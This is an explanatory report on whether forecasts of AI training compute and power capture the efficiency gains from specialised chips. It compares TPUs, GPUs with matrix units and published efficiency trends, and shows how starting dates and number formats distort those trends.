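# Do forecasts of AI training compute capture efficiency gains from specialised chips?

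## What do compute forecasts predict, and where does chip efficiency enter?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ of them. Forecasters care about the quantity because models with more training compute behind them have mostly turned out more capable, and because it has grown steadily enough for people to draw a line through it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, puts the largest training runs at 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that maintains public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, and much of the forecasting literature draws on its numbers.)

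FLOP is a number of operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day would perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The operations used in training require electricity, chips and money, so a forecast of training compute usually comes with a forecast of at least one of those. How much of each the industry will need depends on how efficient the hardware becomes. Hardware improves partly because factories make smaller and better transistors, and partly because engineers design chips for the particular arithmetic that AI uses. Trend lines usually combine both improvements in one number. A forecaster who doesn't know what that number includes can easily count the design gains twice or leave them out.

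### The hardware

The central processing unit (CPU), the main processor in an ordinary computer, can run any program, and most of its circuitry supports that flexibility. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first made for drawing images and contain thousands of small arithmetic circuits that work in parallel. AI developers adopted them because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and this work splits well into parallel pieces. Custom accelerators, such as Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Meta's MTIA, are more specialised and leave out most of the circuitry that neural networks don't need.

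"General-purpose chip" can mean a CPU in one comparison and a GPU in another, and the gain from specialisation depends heavily on which is meant. Epoch AI's hardware dataset covers more than 170 GPUs, TPUs and similar accelerators but no CPUs, so a trend fitted to it doesn't include the original gain from switching from CPUs to GPUs.

GPUs have also become more specialised. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs now contain matrix units (Nvidia calls them tensor cores), which are circuits that do only matrix multiplication. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used features such as matrix units, fast memory and support for low-precision number formats to decide whether an unfamiliar chip counted as an AI chip.

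A number format sets how many bits represent each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats are less precise but need less storage and less work per operation, and developers have steadily moved towards them. Nvidia's H100, the GPU on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 2 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit ones, so a quoted speed is hard to interpret without its format. Epoch AI had this problem in 2024 when interpreting a report that Amazon would offer clusters of up to 100,000 Trainium2 chips with a peak of 65 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Such a cluster would match about 66,000 H100s if that figure referred to 16-bit arithmetic, but only 33,000 if it referred to 8-bit arithmetic.

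### From watts to operations

Thermal design power (TDP) is the manufacturer's rating of a chip's sustained power draw. The H100's TDP is 700 watts, but a data centre needs considerably more power per chip because it also runs CPUs, networking and cooling, and loses some power in distribution. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's servers hold two CPUs for every eight GPUs. Engineers express the cooling and distribution overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment.

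Training runs also fall well short of their chips' peak speed. The share of peak FLOP/s that a run achieves is called utilisation. The training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, averaged 558 × 10¹² FLOP/s per H100, or 56% of the 16-bit peak of 989 × 10¹². Meta's far larger run achieved 38 to 43%. Chips lose time when they wait for slower ones, when the work divides unevenly, when the system pauses to save progress and when heat forces them to slow down. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a framework for modelling such systems, combines all these losses into a single utilisation figure.

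With those terms in hand, training compute follows from an identity:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{site power} \times \text{share reaching the chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per watt} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{duration}$$

The units are consistent, because watts times FLOP/s per watt times seconds gives FLOP. Chip design enters mainly through peak FLOP/s per watt, which is the chip's energy efficiency.

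Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published so much about it. Epoch bases its calculation on a cluster of 16,000 H100s that ran for 72 days. To estimate the whole site's power, Epoch multiplies each chip's 700 watts by 1.96, a ratio derived from an Nvidia reference system, to include the rest of the server and the network. It then multiplies by a PUE of 1.2. The result is roughly 1,700 watts per GPU, or 27 megawatts (MW) for the cluster.

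| Factor | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| Site power | 16,000 × 1,700 W ≈ 27 MW |
| Share reaching the chips | 700 / 1,700 ≈ 0.41 |
| Peak FLOP/s per watt, 16-bit | 10¹⁵ / 700 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Utilisation | about 0.40 |
| Duration | 72 days ≈ 6.2 million seconds |
| Product | about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is as close as inputs this round could be expected to come.

The overhead estimate cancels out of the compute total, because multiplying 27 MW by 0.41 gives back the 16,000 chips at 700 watts each. An error in the 1,700 watts per chip would therefore change the power estimate but not the compute estimate. The 27 MW is a capacity calculated from ratings rather than measured, so the actual draw can differ.

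### Two kinds of forecast

The simplest way to forecast training compute is direct extrapolation, which extends past growth into the future. In May 2024, Epoch AI summarised recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year and recommended that rate as the baseline for future growth, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The figure of 10²⁹ FLOP in *AI in 2030* comes from the same kind of reasoning.

A direct extrapolation of training compute needs no separate adjustment for better chips, because they contributed to the past growth it extends. In Epoch AI's median estimates, the speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training by 1.53, while training compute grew by 4.17. (The three factors multiply to only about 3.6 because Epoch lacks some of the data for some models.) Multiplying the extrapolated growth of 4 to 5 times a year by a further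 1.4 for hardware progress would count that progress twice.

This simple method assumes that the combined growth of all the factors behind training compute will continue. Training time is the most obvious factor that may not keep growing. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. The trend would reach that limit around 2027, but extrapolating total compute would not show it. After that, either developers add chips faster or compute grows more slowly.

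Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This uncertainty compounds, so over six years compute would grow by a factor of about 4,000 at the low end of the interval and about 47,000 at the high end.

There is very little data on the newest models to check the trend line against. The largest known training run on Epoch's list of key findings is still xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Other entries on that list lag behind Epoch's dashboard, so this one may too.) Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and running their models, but not the compute used for any single model. Assuming that closed models sit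 on the trend would be risky. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. OpenAI broke that pattern with GPT-5, which would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training to continue it.

A component forecast multiplies or divides separate trends. Chip efficiency is an explicit input, and it can be wrong. Epoch's 2024 analysis of whether scaling can continue to 2030 uses both methods. It extrapolates training compute directly, from 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP growing 4.1 times a year for six years to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 5,000 times the compute used for Llama 3.1. It then estimates the power for such a run from components. Epoch expects chips to deliver 4 times as many FLOP/s per watt by 2030 (1.28 times a year, its estimate of the trend since 2010), a further factor of 2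 from the move to 8-bit numbers, and training runs 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives a little over 200, so the run would need a little over 200 times Llama 3.1's 27 MW, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

Epoch calls the whole factor of 24 power efficiency, although part of it comes from longer training runs, which spread the same energy over more days. The other two factors describe the hardware, and the power estimate depends considerably on them. Without Epoch's rounding, an efficiency gain of 1.28 times a year compounds to 4.4 over six years, and the estimate is about 5 GW. At 1.34 times a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues report for whole supercomputers, it is about 4 GW. If developers stayed with 16-bit training, Epoch's own calculation would give about 11 GW.

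Other forecasters assume a rate of efficiency improvement. *Green AI Carbon Optimizer* (2026), a preprint that projects AI's energy demand, has four scenarios in which hardware efficiency improves by 10% to 35% a year. At those rates, the energy needed for a fixed amount of work falls by 2030 to 53% of its 2024 level in the slowest scenario and to under 8% in the fastest, so this assumption alone creates a sevenfold difference.

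### Per watt, per area, per dollar

"Hardware efficiency" has at least three meanings in this literature. The identity above uses energy efficiency, which is performance per watt. Some forecasts use "chip efficiency" to mean performance density, which is performance per unit of chip area and doesn't account for power use. Performance density matters to forecasts of chip supply because factories produce silicon by area. Price-performance is the number of operations that a dollar of hardware buys. It depends on the seller's margin as well as on engineering, so a price cut raises it without any change to the chip.

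Performance per unit of chip area, per watt and per dollar can grow at different rates in the same machines. Pilz and colleagues found that in leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, 16-bit performance per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, while performance per watt grew by 1.34. Total performance grew by 2.5 a year and hardware cost by 1.9, which implies that performance per dollar grew by about 1.3. They give no figure for chip area, but if the area of a leading chip had stayed constant, performance per unit of area would also have grown by 1.6 a year. Over six years, it would have grown about 17 times, compared with about 6 times for performance per watt and 5 times for performance per dollar. The gap between area and power arises because chips got faster partly by drawing more power. A forecaster who used the area figure to predict power use over those six years would get about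 a third of the correct amount.

Price-performance has also grown least steadily of the three. *AI in 2030* gives a long-run average of 1.3 times a year for GPUs. Epoch's dashboard shows 1.49 times a year since 2023, but price-performance hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

The relevant meaning of efficiency depends on who is using the forecast. Utilities and grid planners need performance per watt. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply, and *AI in 2030* projects about 10 GW for the largest training runs. Power plants and grid connections take years to build, so overestimating or underestimating efficiency is expensive.

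Forecasts of AI progress tend to rest on price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply a yearly factor of 1.5 for computation per dollar by 2.5 for growing investment to get roughly fourfold yearly growth in training compute. A further factor of 3 for better algorithms raises yearly growth in "effective compute" to about tenfold. They attribute the 1.5 to manufacturing improvements, "Moore's law" and related trends, and include no separate term for chip design. Replacing the 1.5 with 1.3 barely changes growth in a single year, but it cuts the total to about a quarter over the decade they extrapolate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which surveys the evidence for policymakers, also relies on analyses of this kind to conclude that compute per frontier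 model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030.

US export rules of October 2023 used performance density as one test of whether a chip needs a licence, and some AI laws apply only to models above a fixed amount of training compute. The number of models such a law will cover depends on how fast training compute grows. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's database with an estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. If current trends continue, Epoch expects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

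## How much more efficient are AI-specific chips than general-purpose ones?

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's first TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as a CPU server of its day and 14 to 16 times as much as a GPU server. Those GPUs had no matrix units. Google's *TPU v4* (2023) reports that a later TPU did only about twice as much work per watt as an Nvidia GPU with matrix units. By then, Nvidia had built much of what made the TPU efficient into its own chips.

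### How specialisation saves energy

A processor has to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers involved before doing the arithmetic, and on a CPU this preparation uses nearly all the energy. In a 2023 talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally said that one instruction on an ARM mobile CPU takes about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032 picojoules.

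The obvious remedy is to make each instruction do more arithmetic. An ordinary 16-bit GPU instruction multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is two operations. Dally puts the arithmetic at 1.5 picojoules and the overhead at about 30. A tensor-core instruction multiplies small matrices instead. It performs 128 operations on Nvidia's V100, with 110 picojoules of arithmetic and the same 30 of overhead. The energy per operation is then

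$$\frac{30 + 1.5}{2} \approx 16 \text{ pJ} \quad \text{for the ordinary instruction,} \qquad \frac{30 + 110}{128} \approx 1.1 \text{ pJ} \quad \text{for the matrix one.}$$

That is a saving of about 14 times with no change in manufacturing. (The estimates are for an old manufacturing process, so the ratio is more useful than the absolute numbers.)

The first TPU went much further, with an instruction that multiplies a whole batch of inputs by a 256 × 256 grid of weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. For a batch of 200 inputs, that instruction triggers about 13 million multiplications. The TPU also lacks the circuitry that CPUs use to guess which instruction comes next or to reorder their work. Control logic takes up just 2% of the chip's area.

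Matrix multiplication also uses the same numbers repeatedly. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on only 2n² input numbers, so each number takes part in n multiplications. Fetching the number from memory each time would waste a lot of energy. The TPU avoids this with a grid of multipliers called a systolic array. The weights stay in place in the grid, and the inputs enter at one side and move across by one cell per clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the result to a running total. The TPU reads an input from memory once and uses it 256 times. GPUs with tensor cores also reuse data, but in smaller blocks. TPU v4's 128 × 128 grid uses each input 128 times, while the 4 × 4 grids in Nvidia's A100 use each input four times.

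Reading data also takes more energy the farther it is stored from the arithmetic circuits. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory next to those circuits, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip and 640 from separate memory chips. Multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, so one read from off the chip uses as much energy as about 170 multiplications. This is why AI chips have large on-chip memories. When Google tested TPU v4 with 128 MiB of its on-chip memory switched on and off, the chip was 1.18 times as fast and did 1.24 times as much work per watt with the memory on.

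Using shorter numbers also saves energy. Dally gives 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication, 1.1 for a 16-bit one and 0.2 for an 8-bit integer one. The energy falls faster than the number of bits because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. Shorter numbers also take less energy to move, and more multipliers fit on the same silicon. Short formats work less well for training than for inference (running a trained model). The first TPU relied on 8-bit integers, and Google kept buying ordinary GPUs for training.

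Each of these savings depends on the others. Once arithmetic uses little energy, memory accounts for most of the energy that remains, so making arithmetic even more efficient hardly helps.

### Google's first TPU

Google deployed the first TPU in 2015, for inference only. Jouppi and colleagues tested it on six Google applications, which represented 95% of the inference work in the company's data centres. They compared a baseline server with two 18-core Intel Haswell CPUs to the same kind of server fitted with either eight Nvidia K80 GPU dies or four TPUs. Intel made the Haswell in a newer manufacturing process than the TPU's, and the K80 came from the same generation as the TPU, so better manufacturing can't explain the TPU's lead.

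The figures of 17 to 34 and 14 to 16 include the power of the host server. Without it, the TPU's advantage rises to 41 to 83 times over the CPU and 25 to 29 times over the GPU. Google used this second calculation to justify building the chip, and it makes sense for a company deciding what to plug into servers that it needs anyway. For a forecast of total power the first is better, since somebody has to supply the host's electricity too. (The lower end of each range weights the six applications equally, and the upper end weights them by how much Google used them.)

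The researchers measured the speeds, but they based the power figures on thermal design power. There are also two reasons to expect a smaller advantage in training. The TPU used 8-bit integers while the K80 used floating-point numbers. Google's applications also had to answer users quickly, a constraint that doesn't apply to training and that reduced the K80's throughput more than the TPU's. In one application with a 7-millisecond limit, the K80 ran at 37% of its maximum throughput and the TPU at 80%. The TPU's advantage also varied widely by application, with a TPU die ranging from no faster than a K80 die to 60 times as fast.

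The K80 server was only 1.2 to 2.1 times as efficient as the CPU server. Without matrix units and under a tight time limit, the K80 could make little use of its thousands of arithmetic circuits.

### How GPUs became AI chips

Nvidia added matrix units to its data-centre GPUs with the V100 in 2017. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units is on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and about 15 times as fast on the H100. Because both speeds are for the same chip with the same power rating, manufacturing differences don't affect the ratio, and rated performance per watt rises by the same factor. These are datasheet speeds, and Epoch had 16-bit matrix figures for only eight chips.

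On the H100, most of the gain comes from the matrix units themselves. They run about 7 times as fast as the ordinary circuits even with TF32, a 19-bit format that Nvidia designed as a substitute for FP32. Going from TF32 to 16 bits roughly doubles the speed.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of progress because it also rises when a manufacturer neglects 32-bit arithmetic. In later chip data from Epoch AI, it rises from about 8 on the V100 to 15 on the H100 and 35 on the B200, a Blackwell-generation Nvidia GPU. The B200 is slightly slower than the H100 at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, even though it has about twice as much silicon.

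Nvidia's Dally compared the peak inference speed of the K20X, a GPU from 2012, with that of the H100 and found a thousandfold increase in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions such as those for matrices, 2.5 to manufacturing and 2 to sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. These are a vendor's figures for speed per chip rather than per watt, and much of the increase isn't available in 16-bit training.

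Epoch's chip data allow a different breakdown of the same thousandfold gain:

$$\underbrace{17}_{\text{ordinary 32-bit speed}} \times \underbrace{15}_{\text{16-bit matrix units}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{8-bit numbers}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{sparsity}} \approx 1{,}000$$

Dally's three design factors multiply to 400, while the last three factors here multiply to only 60. The two accounts differ in how they credit the extra transistors. Ordinary 32-bit speed rose 17 times because chips gained more circuits and drew more power, among other things, and Dally's 2.5 for manufacturing covers only a small part of that. The number of transistors on an AI chip doubled about every 2.9 years, Epoch AI found, or roughly elevenfold in a decade. A matrix unit is a design choice, but it has to be made of transistors, and denser manufacturing is what makes room for them. I don't think

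 either split is the uniquely correct one.

Speed also grew faster than efficiency over this period. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200 and reports a 5,000-fold gain in speed over twelve years but a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, which implies that power per chip rose about fourfold. Both figures assume 4-bit numbers and sparsity. The B200's 16-bit speed without sparsity is about a ninth of its headline speed, so the efficiency gain at 16 bits is roughly 140-fold, still far more than the factor of 3 that Dally now attributes to manufacturing.

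Google's breakdown for its own chips divides the gains more evenly between manufacturing and design. TPU v4 did 2.7 times as much work per watt as TPU v3 on Google's production applications. *TPU v4* attributes about 40% of the improvement to the move from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre process and the rest to design. If those shares combine multiplicatively, manufacturing contributed a factor of about 1.5 and design about 1.8. Both generations already had matrix units and used 16-bit numbers, so the large one-off gains from those changes had come earlier. Some of the design work, such as switching off the clock signal to idle circuits, would have helped any kind of chip.

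A survey of 28 accelerators from 2012 to 2022 also suggests that efficiency depends largely on design. In *Trends in Energy Estimates for Computing in AI/Machine Learning Accelerators*, Shankar and Reuther (2022) divided each chip's power by its peak speed and found that energy per operation varied 27-fold at 16 bits and 13-fold at 32 bits. They concluded that efficiency varied more between designs in a single year than between manufacturing technologies over the decade. However, their sample mixes large training chips with small inference ones, so some of the variation reflects what the chips were for.

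### Custom chips against modern GPUs

The best-documented comparison between a custom chip and a GPU with matrix units is TPU v4 against the A100. Both chips entered service in 2020 and are made on 7-nanometre processes. The speeds come from published results of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long systems take to train standard models. Google measured the power use itself, on TPUs in its own data centre and on A100s in machines rented from Microsoft.

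| Training benchmark | TPU v4 speed relative to A100 | A100 power | TPU v4 power | TPU v4 work per watt relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (language) | 1.15 | 380 W | 197 W | about 2.2 |
| ResNet (images) | 1.67 | 273 W | 206 W | about 2.2 |

The last column multiplies the speed ratio by the power ratio. The result is approximate because the power figures are for systems of 64 chips and the speed ratios are for systems of about 4,000. The power figures cover the chip and its memory but not the host or the network. Google had an interest in the result, though it used a slightly lower, rounded figure of 2 in its own estimates. The A100 was slower in these comparisons even though its datasheet lists a higher peak speed, at 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s against 275 × 10¹² for the TPU v4.

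Data movement probably explains much of the remaining gap. TPU v4 has four times as much on-chip memory as the A100 and reuses each input more often. The A100 keeps thousands of threads of work ready to run, which requires about 100 times as much register storage (the small memory that feeds the arithmetic circuits). *TPU v4* offers these as likely reasons, without a full accounting. They fit well with Dally's estimate that instruction overhead adds only 16 to 22% to the energy of a matrix instruction, which means that eliminating the overhead would save less than a fifth of the total.

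Specialisation can still bring large gains on narrower work. Recommendation models spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables, which matrix units do badly. TPU v4 has separate circuits for these lookups that use about 5% of its area and power. One of Google's recommendation models ran 5 to 7 times slower without these circuits, when its tables were kept in the host's memory instead.

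For later chips, the available per-watt comparison is based on specifications. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Meta's MTIA at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits and the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10¹², a ratio of 1.5. But Meta designed MTIA mainly for inference, and it is a much smaller chip than the H100. Matching the peak speed of one H100 would take five or six second-version MTIAs, and a training cluster would have to connect them all and supply them with data. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to what Meta would save by training on MTIA.

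Custom chips released since then have peak speeds close to the H100's. Epoch AI collects these from manufacturers' datasheets.

| Chip | Release | Peak 16-bit matrix speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 9.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |

Nvidia's newer GPUs are much faster per chip, but a B200 has two full-size dies, each only slightly faster than an H100. Ranking the chips by efficiency also requires comparable power figures, but Google, for example, listed no thermal design power for TPU v3 or v4.

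Vendors' efficiency claims need particular care. In his 2024 slides, Dally claims 25 times the energy efficiency for Blackwell, yet the B200's peak 16-bit throughput is only 2.2 times the H100's. Most of a gain that large would have to come from shorter number formats and particular inference workloads. In his 2023 slides, he credits the H100 with 9 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per second per watt. Dividing its peak 8-bit throughput by its 700 watts gives 2.9 × 10¹², or 5.7 × 10¹² with sparsity, so his figure presumably leaves out part of the chip's power.

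A modern data-centre GPU is therefore already a specialised AI chip in most of the ways that matter for training, so the difference between custom and general-purpose chips is one of degree. On paper, an H100 is 15 times slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit arithmetic on its matrix units. The rated gap between the H100 and MTIA is a factor of 1.5.

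## Do published efficiency trends include the gains from specialised chips?

Some published trends include the gains from specialised chips and others don't. Estimates of how fast AI hardware improves range from 26% to 49% a year, and much of the spread comes from what each study counted. Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which matrix units don't speed up. A later Epoch estimate for leading chips, 40% a year, seems to use 16-bit matrix arithmetic. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, with graphs by Epoch, gives the most detail on that estimate. Pilz and colleagues measured whole supercomputers. Epoch has also published two trends in operations per dollar, one fitted to GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and another, published in 2026, for chips sold since 2023.

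| Study | Sample | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Specialisation gains in the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 hardware study | 43 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 26% per watt (23–29%) | None from matrix units or shorter formats |
| Epoch AI, leading chips | 9 chips, from 2016 or 2019 | 16-bit matrix, apparently | 40% per watt (30–60%) | Better matrix units, and perhaps their arrival |
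| Pilz and colleagues | 57 supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit | 34% per watt (25–43%) | Better matrix units |
| Epoch AI, GPU prices | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% per dollar (29–36%) | None from matrix units or shorter formats |
| Epoch AI, chip sales | 24 chips, 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% per dollar (36–66%) | Better matrix units, and a little from shorter formats |

(The ranges are confidence intervals, mostly at the 90% level.)

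### What a 32-bit trend leaves out

In a 2023 study, Epoch AI divided each chip's FP32 speed by its thermal design power and found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, a growth rate of 26% a year. FP32 work runs on a GPU's ordinary circuits, so adding matrix units or making them faster wouldn't raise a chip's efficiency on this measure. The 26% does include gains from better manufacturing and from design improvements that also help ordinary arithmetic.

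The choice of number format also changes which chips look efficient. In FP32, the most efficient chip in the study is Nvidia's L40, at about 0.30 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, compared with about 0.10 × 10¹² for the H100. In 16-bit matrix arithmetic, the H100 is more efficient, at 1.4 × 10¹² compared with about 0.6 × 10¹² for the L40. Almost nobody would choose L40s over H100s for a large training run, so the FP32 ranking is wrong for this purpose.

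FP32 efficiency understates even general hardware progress when designers give silicon and power to matrix units instead, so the 26% figure is not a reliable baseline to which AI-specific gains can be added. The B200 draws 1,000 watts against the H100's 700 and is slightly slower in FP32, so its FP32 efficiency is about a third lower, but its 16-bit matrix efficiency is about 60% higher. An FP32 trend extended to the B200 would therefore show efficiency falling between the two Nvidia generations.

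The same study allows a rough test of whether FP32 data capture gains from specialisation, because it also covers 1,948 GPUs of all kinds, most of which were not used for machine learning. If FP32 efficiency reflected AI-specific design, it should have risen faster for AI chips than for this wider group. Instead, the two groups improved at about the same rate. Efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for AI chips and every 2.7 years for the wider group, and this small difference means little because the samples cover different years. AI chips were, however, more efficient on average.

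In its discussion of prices, Epoch warns that FP32 price-performance is biased against specialised chips because it ignores tensor cores and shorter number formats. In its example of two consumer graphics cards, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX provides the most FP32 arithmetic per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivers about ten times as many operations per dollar in a 4-bit integer format. The warning applies equally to Epoch's per-watt trend, which uses the same FP32 speeds.

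When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it put growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year and described tensor cores (Nvidia's matrix units) and shorter number formats as further improvements. It also reports that 16-bit speed has grown by 36% a year, again with matrix units as an additional gain. But its data series labelled FP16 mixes the two kinds of progress, listing the H100's ordinary speed, 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, alongside the B200's matrix speed, 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The like-for-like gain between the two chips is 2.2 times, but those entries make it look like a 17-fold gain in eighteen months.

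### How the first chip decides the rate

The trend in 16-bit efficiency can differ greatly depending on whether it starts before or after Nvidia introduced matrix units. The efficiencies in the table are the speeds in Epoch's chip data divided by Nvidia's power ratings, which are 300 watts for both the P100 and the V100.

| Chip | Release date in Epoch's data | 32-bit, ordinary circuits (10¹² FLOP/s per watt) | 16-bit, fastest circuits (10¹² FLOP/s per watt) |
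|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| V100 | June 2017 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| B200 | March 2024 | 0.06 | 2.2 |

From the P100 in 2016 to the H100 in 2022, 16-bit efficiency rose about 20-fold, or 65% a year. Starting one chip later, with the V100, more than halves the rate to 28% a year (a 3.4-fold rise over five years). With exact release dates, the rates are 59% and 26%. FP32 efficiency rose only about 17% a year from the P100 to the H100.

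Even on its ordinary circuits, the V100, Nvidia's first data-centre GPU with matrix units, is about 1.5 times as fast as the P100 at 16-bit arithmetic, for the same power. Its matrix units are 4 times as fast again. The 20-fold gain therefore breaks down as

$$\underbrace{1.5}_{\text{P100 to V100, ordinary circuits}} \times \underbrace{4}_{\text{switch to matrix units}} \times \underbrace{3.4}_{\text{V100 to H100}} \approx 20$$

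The factor of 4 is a one-time gain, because developers could switch from ordinary circuits to matrix units only once, and after that every competing chip had them too. Without that factor, the improvement from P100 to H100 is about 5-fold, or 28% a year using exact dates, which is very close to the rate from the V100 onwards.

A trend line converts a jump like this into extra yearly growth. If efficiency grows by an underlying factor *g* each year and gains a one-time factor *J* somewhere between the first and last chip, *T* years apart, the apparent yearly growth factor is

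$$g \times J^{1/T}$$

With *g* = 1.27 and *J* = 4, the apparent growth is 60% a year over six years and 43% over twelve. Both figures overstate the underlying rate of 27%, so neither is a good guide to the next six years. The error also compounds. Eight more years at 65% would multiply efficiency by 55, compared with 7 at 28%.

Specialisation has continued to contribute to growth since 2017. The V100's matrix units are 4 times as fast as its ordinary 16-bit circuits, while the H100's are more than 7 times as fast as its own. Between those chips, matrix-unit speed per watt rose 3.4-fold, but ordinary 16-bit speed per watt rose only 1.8-fold, or about 12% a year. The rest of the 3.4-fold gain came from the widening gap between the two kinds of circuit. Some of that widening reflects Nvidia's neglect of the ordinary circuits, so the 12% isn't a clean measure of manufacturing progress. Still,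 a trend that starts with the V100 already includes continuing gains from AI-specific design, and adding a separate yearly bonus for them would count them twice.

A lasting change in slope, unlike the jump of 2017, would require efficiency to keep growing faster than before. Nvidia's flagship chips don't clearly show this. Their efficiency improved by 26 to 28% a year from the V100 to the H100, and EPRI puts the improvement from the H100 to the B200 at 27% a year. The FP32 trends for AI chips and for GPUs in general are about as steep. Specialisation seems to have helped Nvidia sustain its old rate of improvement at a much higher level of efficiency.

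Shorter number formats complicate this picture because they arrive one after another. Each move, from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8, produces a single jump in efficiency, but a regular series of jumps looks like a steady trend while it lasts. Dally credited number formats with a 16-fold gain over ten years, which would be 32% a year if spread evenly. The trends that hold the format fixed at 16 bits exclude these gains.

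### The chips behind the 40% trend

In October 2024, Epoch AI reported that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years, or grown by about 40% a year. EPRI adds that the estimate comes from nine widely used chips, but neither EPRI nor Epoch's short article lists them. EPRI also gives the period inconsistently, as "since 2019" in its text and "since 2016" in its graph caption.

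The discrepancy matters because matrix units arrived between the two start dates. Epoch quotes the leading chips' efficiency in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, so the trend presumably uses the same format. The earliest chip with a 16-bit matrix speed in Epoch's data is Google's TPU v2, from May 2017, followed a month later by the V100. A series that starts in 2016 must include at least one chip without matrix units, measured in some other way, so part of its 40% comes from the jump in efficiency when matrix units were introduced. A series that starts in 2019 includes only chips released after that jump, so its 40% would have to come from sustained improvement.

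The earlier start could easily produce a rate of about 40%. If efficiency grew by 27% a year for eight years, with a fourfold jump at the end of the first year, a line fitted to evenly spaced chips would show growth of about 42% a year. This is lower than the endpoint formula gives, because a fitted line puts less weight on a jump near either end of the period. The nine real chips may not be evenly spaced, so this example can't show which start date is right.

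The later start can be right only if the sample includes chips that improved faster than Nvidia's flagships, as Google's may have. EPRI notes that TPU v6 is 67% more efficient than TPU v5e, which became generally available about a year earlier. The 2.7-fold gain from TPU v3 to TPU v4 is about 39% a year, using the release dates in Epoch's data. Each comparison covers only two chips and relies on Google's figures, but these are the best evidence here that custom accelerators might be improving faster than GPUs.

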